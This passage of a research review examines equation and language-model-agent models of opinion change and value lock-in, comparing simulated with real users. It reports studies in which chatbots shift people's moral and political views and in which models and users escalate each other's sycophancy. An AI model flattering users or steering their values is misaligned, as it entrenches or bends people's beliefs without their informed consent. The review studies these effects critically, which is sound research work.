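Neither the DeGroot nor the Friedkin–Johnsen model allows an opinion to leave the range of the group's starting opinions, so an opinion that does is the clearest sign of a missing term. Pokharel and Dantu found many such cases in a medical task. Three agents received a list of symptoms and gave probabilities for possible diseases. Over five more rounds, each saw one neighbour's previous answer and revised its own.

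In one discussion between three agents running on Llama 3.1 70B, the probability of COVID rose from 0.60 to 0.93. The agents had started with nearly the same probabilities, so averaging would have produced almost no change. Pokharel and Dantu attribute the rise to a hidden anchor, an unstated position that attracts an agent in every round. Their equation works like the one above, except that each agent can have its own anchor. The equation reduces to DeGroot if the anchor has zero strength, and to Friedkin–Johnsen if the anchor is the same as the agent's initial opinion.

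In the fits for Llama, the pull toward the anchor closed an average of 34% of the remaining distance each round. At that strength, three agents starting at 0.60 with an anchor at, say, 0.98 would move to 0.73, 0.81, 0.87, 0.91 and 0.93 over five rounds, about as far as agents moved in the COVID discussion.

The strength was nearly the same in all three models tested, but the anchor's position differed. As a result, the probability of the correct disease rose more than 0.10 above every agent's initial value in 77% of discussions with Llama, 23% with Qwen3 32B and 27% with gpt-oss-20b. These differences depend on the 0.10 cut-off, since about 75% of discussions in every model went past the initial range by at least 0.02.

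Adding adjustable numbers to an equation improves its fit to the data used to set them, so Pokharel and Dantu also tested the equations on discussions they had left out. A score of 1 meant perfect prediction, and 0 meant no better than assuming the average change every time. For Llama, the anchor equation scored 0.44 and the two classical ones about 0.05. For Qwen, it did no better than the classical equations (0.08 against 0.10), and for gpt-oss it did much worse (−0.94 against about 0.13), mostly because of one case it predicted very badly. As Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge, good evidence for hidden anchors therefore comes from one model on one task.

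They present their result as a reply to He and colleagues, who found that the Friedkin–Johnsen model fits well, which implies that opinions stay within the initial range. Both could be right, because the tasks are very different. The anchor also does not guarantee accuracy. Llama's groups moved the most and reached the correct diagnosis least often, in 43% of discussions compared with 57% for each of the other models.

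### People follow the equation less closely

A good fit to agents' behaviour would be reassuring if people followed the same equation. In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026) fitted one equation to 500 text chats in which small groups of people worked on a card-selection puzzle, and to several thousand chats in which three language-model agents worked on variants of it under similar rules. The equation, based on the Friedkin–Johnsen model, predicts whether a participant selects a card from whether they selected it in their last answer, what share of their peers selected it, and whether they selected it before the discussion.

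Peers influenced the language-model agents more than they influenced the people. Initial choices kept some influence in both groups, whereas their weight was negligible in the study by Probine and colleagues. The equation described the agents better than it described the people.

At least on this puzzle, the agents behaved more like the equation than the people did, which casts doubt on the idea that language models free a simulation from crude equations. One likely reason is that the equation averages the views of a person's peers, which suits agents that follow the majority. Tak and colleagues found that agents followed the majority more often than people did, settled on an answer earlier, and brought up fewer of the cards that only one member had chosen at the start. A single person with a good argument can win over a group, but an average gives that person's view the same weight whether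 the argument is good or bad.

The lower human fit could mean that people update less consistently, rather than in a more sophisticated way. The puzzle also has a correct answer, and Tak and colleagues used fairly small models because groups running on GPT-5 solved it almost every time. Nobody has made the same comparison on a question of values.

### A susceptibility and an anchor that nobody states

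These fits suggest that choosing a language model can amount to choosing a susceptibility and an anchor. In the example of the four people at 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1 who consult an AI that broadcasts 0.5, the range of opinions shrinks from 1 to 0.18 if they follow the Friedkin–Johnsen rule with the susceptibility of 0.82 estimated for GPT-4o mini. With Mistral Large's 0.98, it shrinks to 0.02. A researcher using GPT-4o mini would report that some diversity of opinion remains, and one using Mistral Large that practically none does, though neither would have set the susceptibility explicitly.

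Anchors also affect the direction of change. In the gun-control example, a unanimous group ends at 0.63 or 0.39 depending on whether the model is Llama or Gemma.

Hand-coding the rule doesn't entirely remove the problem if the agents still communicate through a language model. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), an explicit equation updates each agent's opinion, but every model distorted the opinions that passed through it. Two GPT models exaggerated them in both directions, Llama 4 Scout shifted them all downward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 amplified mainly the negative ones. With a DeGroot rule, lopsided distortions accumulated into a confident but misplaced consensus. The error stayed small when agents were attached to their initial opinions.

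Still, the mixed group showed that a model's susceptibility can vary. It seems to depend on the prompt, the topic and the other agents, so a researcher who picks a model is accepting a susceptibility that nobody has measured for that simulation.

### How far a good fit reaches

Many different rules can look like averaging when agents are observed for only a few rounds and across a narrow range of opinions. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) reminded an agent of its earlier yes-or-no answer, told it what percentage of its ten peers had answered the opposite, and asked again, testing the full range of percentages. The chance that the agent switched its answer stayed low, rose steeply around a threshold and then levelled off. Under an averaging rule, each additional dissenter would be expected to raise that chance by about the same amount. A straight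 line fitted to the steep part would be accurate there but inaccurate at both ends.

Gemini 1.5 Flash switched its answer only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o mini switched even when only a minority did. Yet GPT-4o mini had the lowest susceptibility when He and colleagues tested five agents on one model. On questions about core values, Gemini agents held on to a "yes" under heavy opposition but gave up a "no" easily, and on questions about attitudes the pattern was reversed. A single susceptibility value cannot represent this dependence on the direction of change. Thresholds may also explain some of the jumps that Composta and colleagues saw where the Friedkin–Johnsen equation moved opinions smoothly.

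The weights can also change during a discussion. Brockers and colleagues let each influence weaken over time in their equation, and found that most opinion change happened in the first one or two exchanges. Suppose two agents each move 20% of the way toward the other in the first round. If that share stays constant, less than 1% of their initial disagreement remains after ten rounds. If it halves every round, about 39% remains however long they talk. Both rules produce the same first exchange, but in a simulation of years of contact with an AI, the constant share would lead to consensus and the halving share to lasting disagreement.

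## Predictions of value lock-in from equations and from language-model agents

Two research groups have used equations to model the feedback loop between people and AI. Both predict lock-in, but of different kinds. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, each person has an assistant that holds them close to their own past values. In the model by Qiu and colleagues, a single AI serves everybody, and the whole population becomes certain of one belief. Qiu and colleagues then replaced their equations with language models in stages, so readers can see what happens to the prediction at each stage.

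### Assistants with an outdated picture of their users

Tomašev and colleagues treat the values of user $i$ as a point $V_i$ and the assistant's picture of those values as another point, $M_i$. A further point, $E$, stands for the values that would serve people best under current social conditions. The user and the assistant's picture move in steps:

$$M_i(t+1)=(1-\lambda)\,M_i(t)+\lambda\,V_i(t)$$

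$$V_i(t+1)=V_i(t)+\alpha\,(M_i(t)-V_i(t))+w_{\text{learn}}\,(E(t)-V_i(t))+w_{\text{soc}}\,(\bar V_i(t)-V_i(t))+\text{noise}$$

In the upper equation, the assistant's estimate of the user's values is a running average of the user's past values, and it catches up with the user's current values faster when the learning rate $\lambda$ is higher. In the lower equation, the user's values move partly toward that estimate, partly toward the values that suit current conditions, and partly toward $\bar V_i$, the average of their social contacts' values. The noise term represents people exploring on their own. The standard simulation follows 1,000 users and their assistants for 10,000 steps.

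Tomašev and colleagues call $\alpha$ the alignment strength. It measures how strongly conversations with the assistant pull the user back toward the assistant's picture of what the user wants. The name can mislead, because people usually call an assistant well aligned if that picture is accurate, and in this model accuracy depends mostly on $\lambda$. Tomašev and colleagues accept that their usage may not be standard and suggest "AI influence" as an alternative reading. The pull works like the attachment to an initial opinion in the Friedkin–Johnsen model, except that the position it pulls toward moves, trailing behind the user.

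If social conditions change at a steady speed, users follow at the same speed but stay behind. The number of steps by which they lag is

$$\frac{1}{w_{\text{learn}}}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

so a stronger pull always means a longer lag. Conditions can also shift suddenly. The table works out both cases from the equations, using the default rates of $\lambda=0.1$ and $w_{\text{learn}}=0.05$. For the sudden shift, it assumes that user and assistant both fitted the old conditions.

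| Alignment strength | Lag when conditions change steadily | Share of a sudden shift not yet made up after 120 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no influence) | 20 steps | 0.2% |
| 0.1 (default) | 40 steps | 6% |
| 0.5 | 120 steps | 37% |

Tomašev and colleagues use "value lock-in" to mean this slowness. In one simulation, they shifted conditions abruptly at step 30 and ended the run at step 150. They describe the users with an alignment strength of 0.5 as trapped, but at the default rates, the equations imply that these users would have made up 98% of the shift after 500 steps. Tomašev and colleagues also prove that the effect of any single shock fades for all positive parameter values. Their equations therefore predict slow recovery, with a permanent lag only if conditions keep changing.

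Users in the model don't notice the problem because they judge the assistant by how well it matches them, not how well it suits the world. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. With default settings and conditions that keep moving in one direction, the assistant's picture is only 0.02 away from the user's values, so the user relies on it more than 99% of the time. But the user's values are 0.08 away from the ones that would serve them best. At an alignment strength of 0.5, that distance triples, and the user relies on the assistant just as much.

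Losing trust in the assistant would not free these users from its influence either. In the version that Tomašev and colleagues solve and simulate, $\alpha$ is constant, so an assistant influences its user as strongly as before even when the user has nearly stopped consulting it. They first give a more general rule in which influence depends on use, but drop it for simplicity. Had they kept it, a large shock might partly correct itself by driving users away from outdated assistants.

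The personal assistants also don't make people more alike. When conditions stay constant, each assistant's picture eventually comes to match its user, so the pull disappears and does not affect the final values. Social influence can still collapse diversity in this model. Two communities best served by opposite values, +1 and −1, both end up near 0 if their members listen to each other far more than they learn from experience.

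That changes in an extension where the developer gives every assistant the same fixed values. If those values are 0, the assistants weigh them as heavily as the user's values, and the other rates stay at their defaults, the two communities end at +0.5 and −0.5 even if nobody talks to anybody else. The pull toward a fixed point has the same form as the bias that Probine and colleagues fitted to language-model agents.

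In another extension, institutions follow what people currently value, so users whose values change slowly also slow the change in conditions. If institutions close 5% of the gap to the average person's values in each step, conditions change at half the speed that outside events alone would produce when assistants have no influence. The fraction falls to a third at the default alignment strength and to a seventh at a strength of 0.5.

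These effects count as harm only under the model's assumption that people should move toward $E$. If social conditions start to reward persecution, an assistant that reminds its user of their older values may do some good. Tomašev and colleagues give the erosion of human rights protections as an example and acknowledge that their equations don't distinguish improvements from harmful shifts.

### Counting the same evidence twice

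In Qiu and colleagues' model, everyone tries to estimate an unknown true value and makes a new, imperfect observation of it each round. Each person also has a level of confidence in their estimate, which the DeGroot, Friedkin–Johnsen and bounded-confidence rules leave out. When a person learns someone else's estimate, they average it with their own, giving more weight to the estimate held with more confidence, and add the two levels of confidence together. This is correct if the two estimates rest on separate evidence.

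A person's total confidence $q_i$ therefore follows

$$q_i(t+1)=p_i(t+1)+\sum_j w_{ij}\,q_j(t)$$

where $p_i$ is the confidence that comes from the person's own observations and $w_{ij}$ is their trust in agent $j$. At a trust of 1, person $i$ takes $j$'s confidence at face value; at 0.1, they count only a tenth of it. The trust matrix collects all these numbers. For one AI (agent 1) and $N-1$ people who talk only to the AI, its entries are

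$$w_{1j}=\lambda_1,\qquad w_{j1}=\lambda_2\qquad (j=2,\dots,N)$$

and 0 everywhere else. Here $\lambda_1$ is the AI's trust in each person and $\lambda_2$ is each person's trust in the AI. Neither has anything to do with the learning rate $\lambda$ in the other model. The rows need not add up to 1, as they must in the DeGroot model, so confidence can grow as it travels.

The problem arises because people treat the AI as a separate source, although it has learned from them. With 100 people, one AI ($N=101$) and a trust of 0.12 in each direction, the AI gives a single observation 0.12 of its original weight. It then passes the observation on to all 100 people, who each give it 0.12 of that weight, or 0.0144 of the original. Across all 100 people, the repeated observation has 1.44 times its original weight. A second pass through the AI raises this to 2.07, and 20 passes raise it to about 1,470.

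With a trust of 0.08 each way, the same calculation gives $100\times0.08\times0.08=0.64$. The echoes shrink to 0.64, 0.41, 0.26 and so on, and all together they add up to less than twice the original. People end up more confident than they should be, but new observations still count and the estimates converge on the truth. The dividing line is

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2=1$$

When trust is above the threshold, the weight of old evidence grows exponentially, while people's own observations add only a fixed amount of confidence per round. At a trust of 0.12, an observation ends up with about 1/9,000 of the weight of one made 50 rounds earlier. The population settles on whatever its early observations suggested, and Qiu and colleagues prove that the probability of this matching the true value exactly is zero. They also show that the result holds if trust varies slowly and stays above the threshold.

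This is a stronger form of lock-in than slow recovery, since no realistic amount of later evidence can move the group. But a final belief that is "not exactly the true value" can still be very close to it. With a trust of 0.12, solving the equations gives a typical final error of only 3% to 4% of the error in a single observation, because the errors in the early observations of 100 independent people already largely cancel out. If the theorem describes a danger, it is less the size of the final error than the group's certainty, which would prevent it from adjusting if the true value later changed.

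The threshold also depends on how trust changes as the population grows. At a constant trust of 0.08, 157 people are enough for lock-in. Qiu and colleagues caution that people tend to trust less as groups get larger, and that a poll of millions may sway a reader less than a talk with a few friends. If the AI averaged its users' confidence instead of adding it up, $\lambda_1$ would be $1/(N-1)$, and lock-in would require a $\lambda_2$ above 1, meaning that people trust the AI more than themselves.

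How the theorem would apply to values is unclear. People can observe a quantity well or badly, but there may be no true answer to whether population decline is good. If there isn't, the distinction between converging on the truth and converging on something else is meaningless. Qiu and colleagues argue that a population could still lock in harmful beliefs, such as support for slavery. The double counting could indeed make people too sure of a value they had picked up from one another, but the equations don't specify what would count as an independent observation of a value.

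In *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026) propose a threshold in how much people rely on AI. Their three variables are human cognitive ability, the quality of the data that people and AI produce together, and the capability of the AI. Heavy reliance reduces people's ability and produces AI-generated text that lowers the quality of the data, which the AI then trains on. In their simulations, all three variables grow at low reliance and level off at moderate reliance. At high reliance, human ability and data quality decline while the AI settles into a state with little diversity.

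Wu and colleagues call their model conceptual and do not claim to have validated it. It concerns knowledge more than values, and it does not represent individual people, so it has no personal updating rule that a language model could replace. With the relations they use in the simulation, the equations have a single, stable equilibrium for every positive level of reliance, and this equilibrium moves smoothly as reliance increases. The model therefore supports a gradual decline better than a sudden shift at the threshold they describe, where one long-run outcome loses its stability to another.

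### Replacing the equations in stages

Qiu and colleagues first used a language model only for the AI, which they called the authority. It read everyone's beliefs in its prompt and announced a summary. The people still followed Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. When the question concerned a number, the population became overconfident and wrong, as it had in the equations.

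The researchers then tried a statement about values, expressing each person's belief as a probability that the statement was true. For "Barack Obama is a good president", beliefs started around 0.5 and ended at 0.89. Double counting could have caused this rise by amplifying a slight early lean. A pro-Obama bias in the language model could also have skewed its summaries. Running the simulation with the opposite statement would help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers don't mention doing so.

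In the main simulation, language models played the people as well. The researchers used 100 agents running on GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, and the same model served as the authority. The topics and the initial beliefs came from Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, a forum where users invite others to argue them out of an opinion:

- Public discourse, and with it the public, has become stupider since Donald Trump's election in 2016.
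- Population decline is a great thing for future young generations.
- *Citizens United*, the US Supreme Court's 2010 ruling on political spending, was the worst thing to happen to American politics.
- The Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not stepping down after her second cancer diagnosis.

In each round, an agent told the authority its belief. The authority read beliefs from the group and replied with its own belief. After a reminder of how much it trusted the authority, the agent restated its position in fewer than ten words. To plot the results, another language model placed every belief on a scale from 0 to 1 between two opposing statements, chosen as the extremes of the initial range of beliefs.

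Diversity of opinion collapsed on all four topics, and each group ended near 0.1 or 0.9. On Ginsburg, opinions began in two camps averaging near 0.5, but nearly all were around 0.9 after 200 rounds. Qiu and colleagues report the same pattern across eight runs with different topics and starting distributions. Some agents reversed their views. On population decline, they went from warning that a shrinking workforce would hurt innovation to saying that a well-managed decline benefits future generations. On Trump, agents shifted from blaming the president to blaming "societal, political, and media factors".

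An end point of 0.1 or 0.9 sounds more radical than it is. The Ginsburg scale runs from the claim that her refusal to retire was a catastrophe to the claim that it was a personal choice that does not diminish her legacy. Many people would call the second view moderate. If the group ended at that milder end, as the published transcripts suggest, then it reached a polite compromise, even though its score looks extreme.

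### What made the agents agree

The theorem doesn't predict the move from 0.5 to 0.9. The people in its model average their estimates, and the average stays within the range of those estimates however often they count the same evidence. With two equal camps, similar confidence and no new observations, the group should have become very sure of a value near 0.5. The language-model agents also had no observations to make and no confidence to add up, apart from whatever their ten words conveyed. So the network of who talks to whom is the same as in the equations, but a different process runs on it.

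Much of that process comes from the prompts. They describe the agents as "keen to update" and the authority as having expertise, and they instruct agents to take an unambiguous stance rather than say "it's a complex issue". All of this favours large moves toward the authority, although the prompt for consulting the authority also describes the agent's belief as strong. The update prompt contains only the topic, the agent's latest belief, the authority's belief and the level of trust. It has no persona and no record of the agent's initial belief, which Jang and colleagues found effective in limiting changes of side. Nothing in the update prompt therefore represents the Friedkin–Johnsen model's attachment to an initial opinion.

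In one exchange, an agent believed that Justice Ginsburg's pride had ruined her legacy. The authority replied that her decision to stay on the Court reflected resilience and dedication. The prompt gave the agent only "slightly elevated" trust in the authority, yet after this single reply the agent said that resilience had justified the decision.

Another exchange seems to contain a technical error. The authority called the decision a balance of duty and resilience, but the agent's next prompt gave the authority's belief as "a selfish choice", which was the agent's own view. The agent took its own view as confirmation, a small, accidental case of the double counting in the theorem, and concluded that Ginsburg had failed her ideals.

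The authority's instructions may explain why groups ended at one side and not in the middle. Its instructions were to choose one of the beliefs already in the group, which amounts to copying rather than averaging, and copying between two camps tends to end with everyone in one of them. If each agent adopted a belief picked at random from the group in every round, 100 agents split evenly between two statements would become unanimous after about 139 rounds on average, by a standard formula from population genetics. About four runs in five would get there within the 200 rounds of the Ginsburg simulation. This is only a benchmark, because the real agents did not copy at random and the authority sometimes wrote a new sentence, but it shows that a group can collapse to one extreme without any trust, expertise or evidence.

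*When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) makes the general case for such a benchmark. It describes groups of language-model agents that must agree on a name when no name is better than another. A random early choice enters other agents' prompts and serves as evidence for the next choice, until everyone agrees. The paper calls this memetic drift and recommends ruling it out before attributing a consensus to reasoning or bias. Drift is weaker in larger populations and when agents exchange more information, so it may not fully explain the result for 100 agents.

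Repeated runs on the same topic could help distinguish these causes. If the outcome depended on chance, the topic should end near 0.1 in some runs and near 0.9 in others. If it depended on the language model's own position, the topic should end on the same side every time, even from a starting distribution skewed the other way. All eight runs reportedly ended near one extreme or the other, which fits both explanations. Qiu and colleagues mention that agents retreated to hedged positions more often with some language models than with others, which suggests that the model's training had some influence.

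Qiu and colleagues don't describe a run with the same 100 agents and no authority, which would be the most useful comparison. Even without an AI adviser, other groups of language-model agents have agreed more than people do, so some of the collapse might have happened anyway. In the comparison run, the agents could update alone or read a few beliefs picked at random from the group. If they converged just as fast, the simulation would be evidence about GPT-4.1 Nano rather than about a loop between people and AI. I suspect the authority does speed up convergence, since it connects every agent to all the others, but the size of its effect is unknown.

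The simulation also did not test the theorem's threshold. The equations predict lock-in when trust is high and convergence on the truth when it is low, so a direct test would be to lower trust until the collapse stops. The trust levels in the published transcripts are all above neutral, such as "mildly high" and "moderately high". Nobody knows whether "slightly elevated" corresponds to 0.12, 0.08 or something else, and the agent that changed its mind about Ginsburg suggests that the wording may hardly matter.

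The simulation also measured only agreement. It could not show whether the shared belief would resist opposing evidence, because the agents never received any. Qiu and colleagues leave this question to future work. The agents changed their beliefs easily during the runs, so they might well have changed them again if given a good argument for the other side, which would mean the consensus was never locked in.

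### The version that Qiu and colleagues discarded

Qiu and colleagues had reason to be careful about causes because an earlier simulation had misled them. In it, 100 simulated users shared a list of 100 statements representing the internet. Each round, every user asked an AI tutor about one statement, added a new statement based on the answer, and could move one item up or down the list. The tutor read the updated list before the next round. Since the additions doubled the list, the program then cut it back to the top 100.

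In two of three runs, a single topic took over the entire list. Statements about research integrity dominated one run from round 700, and statements about the thalamus, a part of the brain, dominated the other from round 1,900. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the list's cap of 100 statements, so they concluded that the cap was the main cause of what had looked like lock-in from the loop between users and tutor. They dropped the design and described it in an appendix.

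It was the right decision, and few papers report such a failure so openly. The users and the tutor had conversed sensibly throughout, and the outcome matched the hypothesis, so neither suggested that a storage limit was responsible. The researchers discovered this by switching off the limit. A similar test of the later simulation would switch off the authority, the ban on calling an issue complex, or the instruction to pick an existing belief.

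### Mixed evidence from real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They measured the diversity of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in what users wrote. This diversity fell over time among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users, and both trends were statistically significant.

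The results were more consistent around the three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. On the main measure, the trend in diversity turned downward at each date. In a separate analysis of the most active users, which controlled for the time and the person, the results also pointed downward on all six measures, but only two were significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

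This is also an imperfect measure of lock-in because it records how varied the concepts in users' messages are, not which side users take. People could write about fewer moral topics and still disagree as much as ever, or grow closer in their views while writing about many. The data therefore can't show whether real users' opinions collapse as they do in the simulations.

### Simple models before expensive ones

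Tomašev and colleagues recommend using equations before running simulations with language-model agents. Equations run quickly, so a researcher can try thousands of combinations of settings and find the regions where something goes wrong. In the team's own model, for example, recovery from a shock becomes much slower when alignment strength is above 0.25 and the assistant's learning rate is below 0.1. Researchers could then focus their computing time on that region, using agents that argue and flatter in words. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest exposing populations of such agents to sudden social change, and using sycophantic agents to study flattery. They add that no simulation can replace studying what happens when people adopt the technology.

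This approach saves computation only if the language-model agents have something that corresponds to the settings of the equations. A researcher can set $\alpha$ to 0.25, but the nearest equivalent for a language-model agent is a phrase about trust in the prompt. Researchers must first measure that phrase's effect, or the language-model simulation may cover a quite different region from the one they identified with the equations.

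Equations may be at least as useful for showing which comparisons the later simulation needs. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the path users would take without any influence from their assistants, and the estimated harm is the distance from that path. A simulation of social change with language-model agents would need the same baseline. Without it, assistants could look harmless only because the language model's own position is close to the new conditions, or harmful only because it is close to the old ones.

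## Real and simulated users in conversation with AI

In the lock-in simulation by Qiu and colleagues, an agent reversed its view of Justice Ginsburg after a single reply from the AI. Predictions about human–AI value change depend on whether real people respond to an AI similarly, especially over several turns.

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people discussed 20 moral dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that argued either from fixed rules or from consequences. Participants shifted toward the kind of reasoning their chatbot used. Two weeks later, the difference between the groups had shrunk from 0.90 to 0.53 standard deviations for rule-based judgement and from 0.98 to 0.73 for judgement by consequences.

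In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale, then had a chatbot argue for a different rating. Lenient ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 two weeks later. Strict ratings fell less, from 7.5 to 7.1, and were 7.0 two weeks later. The chatbot always argued toward the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway, but Teng and colleagues report that they ruled this out as the cause with control analyses.

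Tests with a single message probably understate such effects. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a conversation with GPT-4o moved UK adults' political opinions 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. Spoken conversations in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) also shifted opinions, even when the model had no instruction to persuade.

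The average shift also doesn't show how individuals change. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked participants for their belief after every message from GPT-5. Of 84 people, 44 hardly changed their belief (0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1), while the other 40 shifted by 0.44 on average, mostly early on, and then partly reverted. Simulated people who make frequent small shifts, like those in the study by Pohl and colleagues, could match the average of these two groups without resembling either.

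### 530 people and their simulated counterparts

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, compared real and simulated users in the same experiment. They brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had described their values and rated chatbot replies two years earlier. Each person talked with four models without knowing which was which:

- an ordinary version of Meta's Llama;
- a version fine-tuned on the earlier ratings of all participants together;
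- a version fine-tuned to each participant's own ratings as well;
- a Llama model whose prompt contained a description of the participant.

The participants held one round of conversations on each of four topics: anything they liked, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing. After each round they ranked the four models. GPT-4o then simulated each participant, using the person's demographic details and self-descriptions. It held its own conversations with the same models and ranked them too.

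The simulated users ranked the models in the same overall order as the real people had, and the strength of preference for each model correlated at 0.98. But they matched individual people's rankings only slightly more closely than guessing would. Of the six pairs that four models make, a simulated user ordered about 3.3 as the real person had, while guessing would match three. When GPT-4o read the person's actual conversations instead of holding its own, it matched about 3.7. People were not perfectly consistent either. Kirk and colleagues compared each person's ranking with the scores the same person had given the models, and about 4.7 pairs agreed.

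The overall ranking could come out right because the researchers shuffled the order of the models. Simulated users ranked the first model in their prompt as the best 45% of the time, and the last one only 7% of the time. People ranked the model in each position as the best between 23% and 29% of the time. Shuffling put each model first equally often, so the bias cancelled out in the average but still distorted individual rankings. With a fixed order, the simulation could have ranked the wrong model first.

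Simulated users were also much more alike than real users, especially when they talked about their emotional wellbeing. They favoured familiar policy debates such as universal basic income and remote work, while only real users raised abortion, Israel–Palestine and UK immigration. A simulation of value change that lets its users choose their topics may therefore omit the subjects on which users' values differ most.

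### Who flatters whom

Kirk and colleagues also looked for a feedback loop within conversations. A language model scored every turn from 1 to 10 for sycophancy, which for users meant excessive praise and unwarranted agreement. The researchers then estimated how far each side's score depended on the other side's previous one. Leaving out the terms for individual people and conversations, the equations are

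$$u_t=a\,m_{t-1}+c\,u_{t-1},\qquad m_t=b\,u_{t-1}+d\,m_{t-1}$$

where $u_t$ is the user's score at turn $t$ and $m_t$ the model's. The coefficient $a$ measures how the user responds to the model, and $b$ how the model responds to the user. The researchers ran the same analysis for relationship-seeking, which means treating the other party as a friend.

| Coefficient | Sycophancy: people | Sycophancy: simulated | Relationship-seeking: people | Relationship-seeking: simulated |
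|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's effect on user ($a$) | 0.057 | 0.057 | 0.074 | −0.016 |
| User's effect on model ($b$) | 0.151 | −0.084 | 0.139 | −0.084 |

In human conversations, both sycophancy coefficients are positive, so people and models escalated each other's flattery, but the loop is weak. The product of the two coefficients is about 0.009, so less than 1% of a user's extra flattery comes back to that user through the model. If both sides carried over the same share of their own flattery from one turn to the next, that share would have to exceed about 91% for flattery to grow without limit.

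Simulated users scored higher for flattery than real users, averaging 3.4 against 1.2, and nine in ten human scores were the lowest possible. From their first reply onward, simulated users flattered more than the models did, whereas people flattered less than the models. When a simulated user became more flattering, the model became less flattering at its next turn.

The coefficient that describes the user's reaction is the same for people and for GPT-4o, so on flattery the simulated users responded to the models about as people do. The models behaved differently because they were talking to a different kind of user. A developer who tested only with simulated users would see a self-correcting loop and might conclude that flattery does not escalate.

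Real users warmed to a relationship-seeking model, one that acted like a friend. GPT-4o, simulating the user, did not reproduce this reaction. It was steadily friendly, and its friendliness depended on its own previous turn and hardly at all on what the model had said.

These coefficients come from the 59% of conversations that had at least three user turns, and they show which behaviors tend to follow which, but not what causes them. They also describe people's manner rather than their values, since nobody in PRISM-X reported an opinion both before and after a conversation. Still, agreement that leads to more agreement is one way an AI could entrench what a person already thinks, and the simulation got the direction of this feedback loop wrong.

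### Simulators since GPT-4o

GPT-4o was already an old model at the time of this comparison, and Kirk and colleagues say that their simple role-play prompts do not show the best that simulation can do. But other models show the same excess of goodwill. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found the simulated users too cooperative, too uniform and too positive in their feedback. Training on real dialogues can hide these differences almost completely. Judges who saw a real dialogue beside one by the simulator in *TRACER* (2026) picked the real one 49.5% of the time, about chance, whereas they spotted general-purpose models in over 98% of cases. This tests whether simulated users sound human, but not whether they are influenced by the same things as real users.

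Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, compared how often real and simulated users disputed an assistant's reply, using WildChat conversations in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Real users disputed the reply after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. GPT-6 Luna, playing the same users from the same point in the conversation, did so 27.1% of the time in both cases.

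GPT-6 Luna's response depended on whether the assistant was right. It disputed 58% of endorsements when a grading model considered the endorsed claim wrong, and 16% when it considered the claim correct. In one conversation, a user had argued that nothing ever really falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user went on defending the idea, while GPT-6 Luna, in the user's role, explained why it was mistaken. The simulated user was again pulled toward the model's own position, this time in a conversation with an AI.

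Other simulators did better. In a smaller sample, Claude Opus 5.5 disputed 43% of challenges and 24% of endorsements. It distinguished between the two at least as sharply as people did, but argued about twice as often. A simulator can match people on how often they argue without matching how differently they respond to challenges and endorsements, or the reverse. Huang recommends checking that difference for each simulator.

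Even the overall ranking, the strong point of PRISM-X, can be unreliable in tests of persuasion. Moore and colleagues tested six persuaders, five of them language models, on three kinds of simulated person. The sixth persuader only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false", followed by the proposition. It came second when an ordinary prompted language model played the person, and first when that model's prompt also listed related beliefs. In one case, the simulated person's belief that governments should have the right to censor the internet stayed at 0.03 after a debate with GPT-5 but jumped to 0.92 after repetition, although the repeated sentence called the proposition false. The repeater came last with the third kind of simulated person, which updates beliefs by an explicit rule. Moore and colleagues did not test repetition on people, but it would be surprising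 if it persuaded them better than four of the five language models did.

### Groups of people and agents

People also talk with AI in groups, where its effect may depend on how many of the participants are AI. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 24 players in a group and showed them all the same tangram, an abstract figure made of simple shapes. In each of 40 rounds, every player described it in one sentence, then saw a random partner's description and a score for how similar the two descriptions were. Higher scores earned money. Some players were agents running on a Qwen model, and the human players knew only that some of the others might be AI.

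| Share of agents | People in the group | Final similarity of descriptions | Change from all-human group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0.695 | – |
| 12.5% | 21 | 0.751 | +8.0% |
| 33.3% | 16 | 0.534 | −23.1% |
| 50% | 12 | 0.594 | −14.5% |
| 75% | 6 | 0.725 | +4.3% |

A few agents helped the group agree, more agents disrupted agreement, and a large majority of agents restored it around the agents' way of describing the figure. When agents made up a third or more of the group, people moved toward the agents' initial descriptions more than the agents moved toward theirs. At 12.5%, the agents seemed to move more than the people did, but there were only three agents and the difference was not statistically significant. The group with three agents described a sitting rabbit, while the group with 18 listed triangles and squares. People in groups with more agents were less happy with the final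 description.

A curve that rises, falls and rises again is a demanding test for simulated people, because a simple rule can match the ends and miss everything between. Let $p$ be the share of agents, $V_h$ and $V_a$ the initial variance of descriptions among people and among agents, and $D$ the distance between the average human and the average agent description. The variance of the whole group is then

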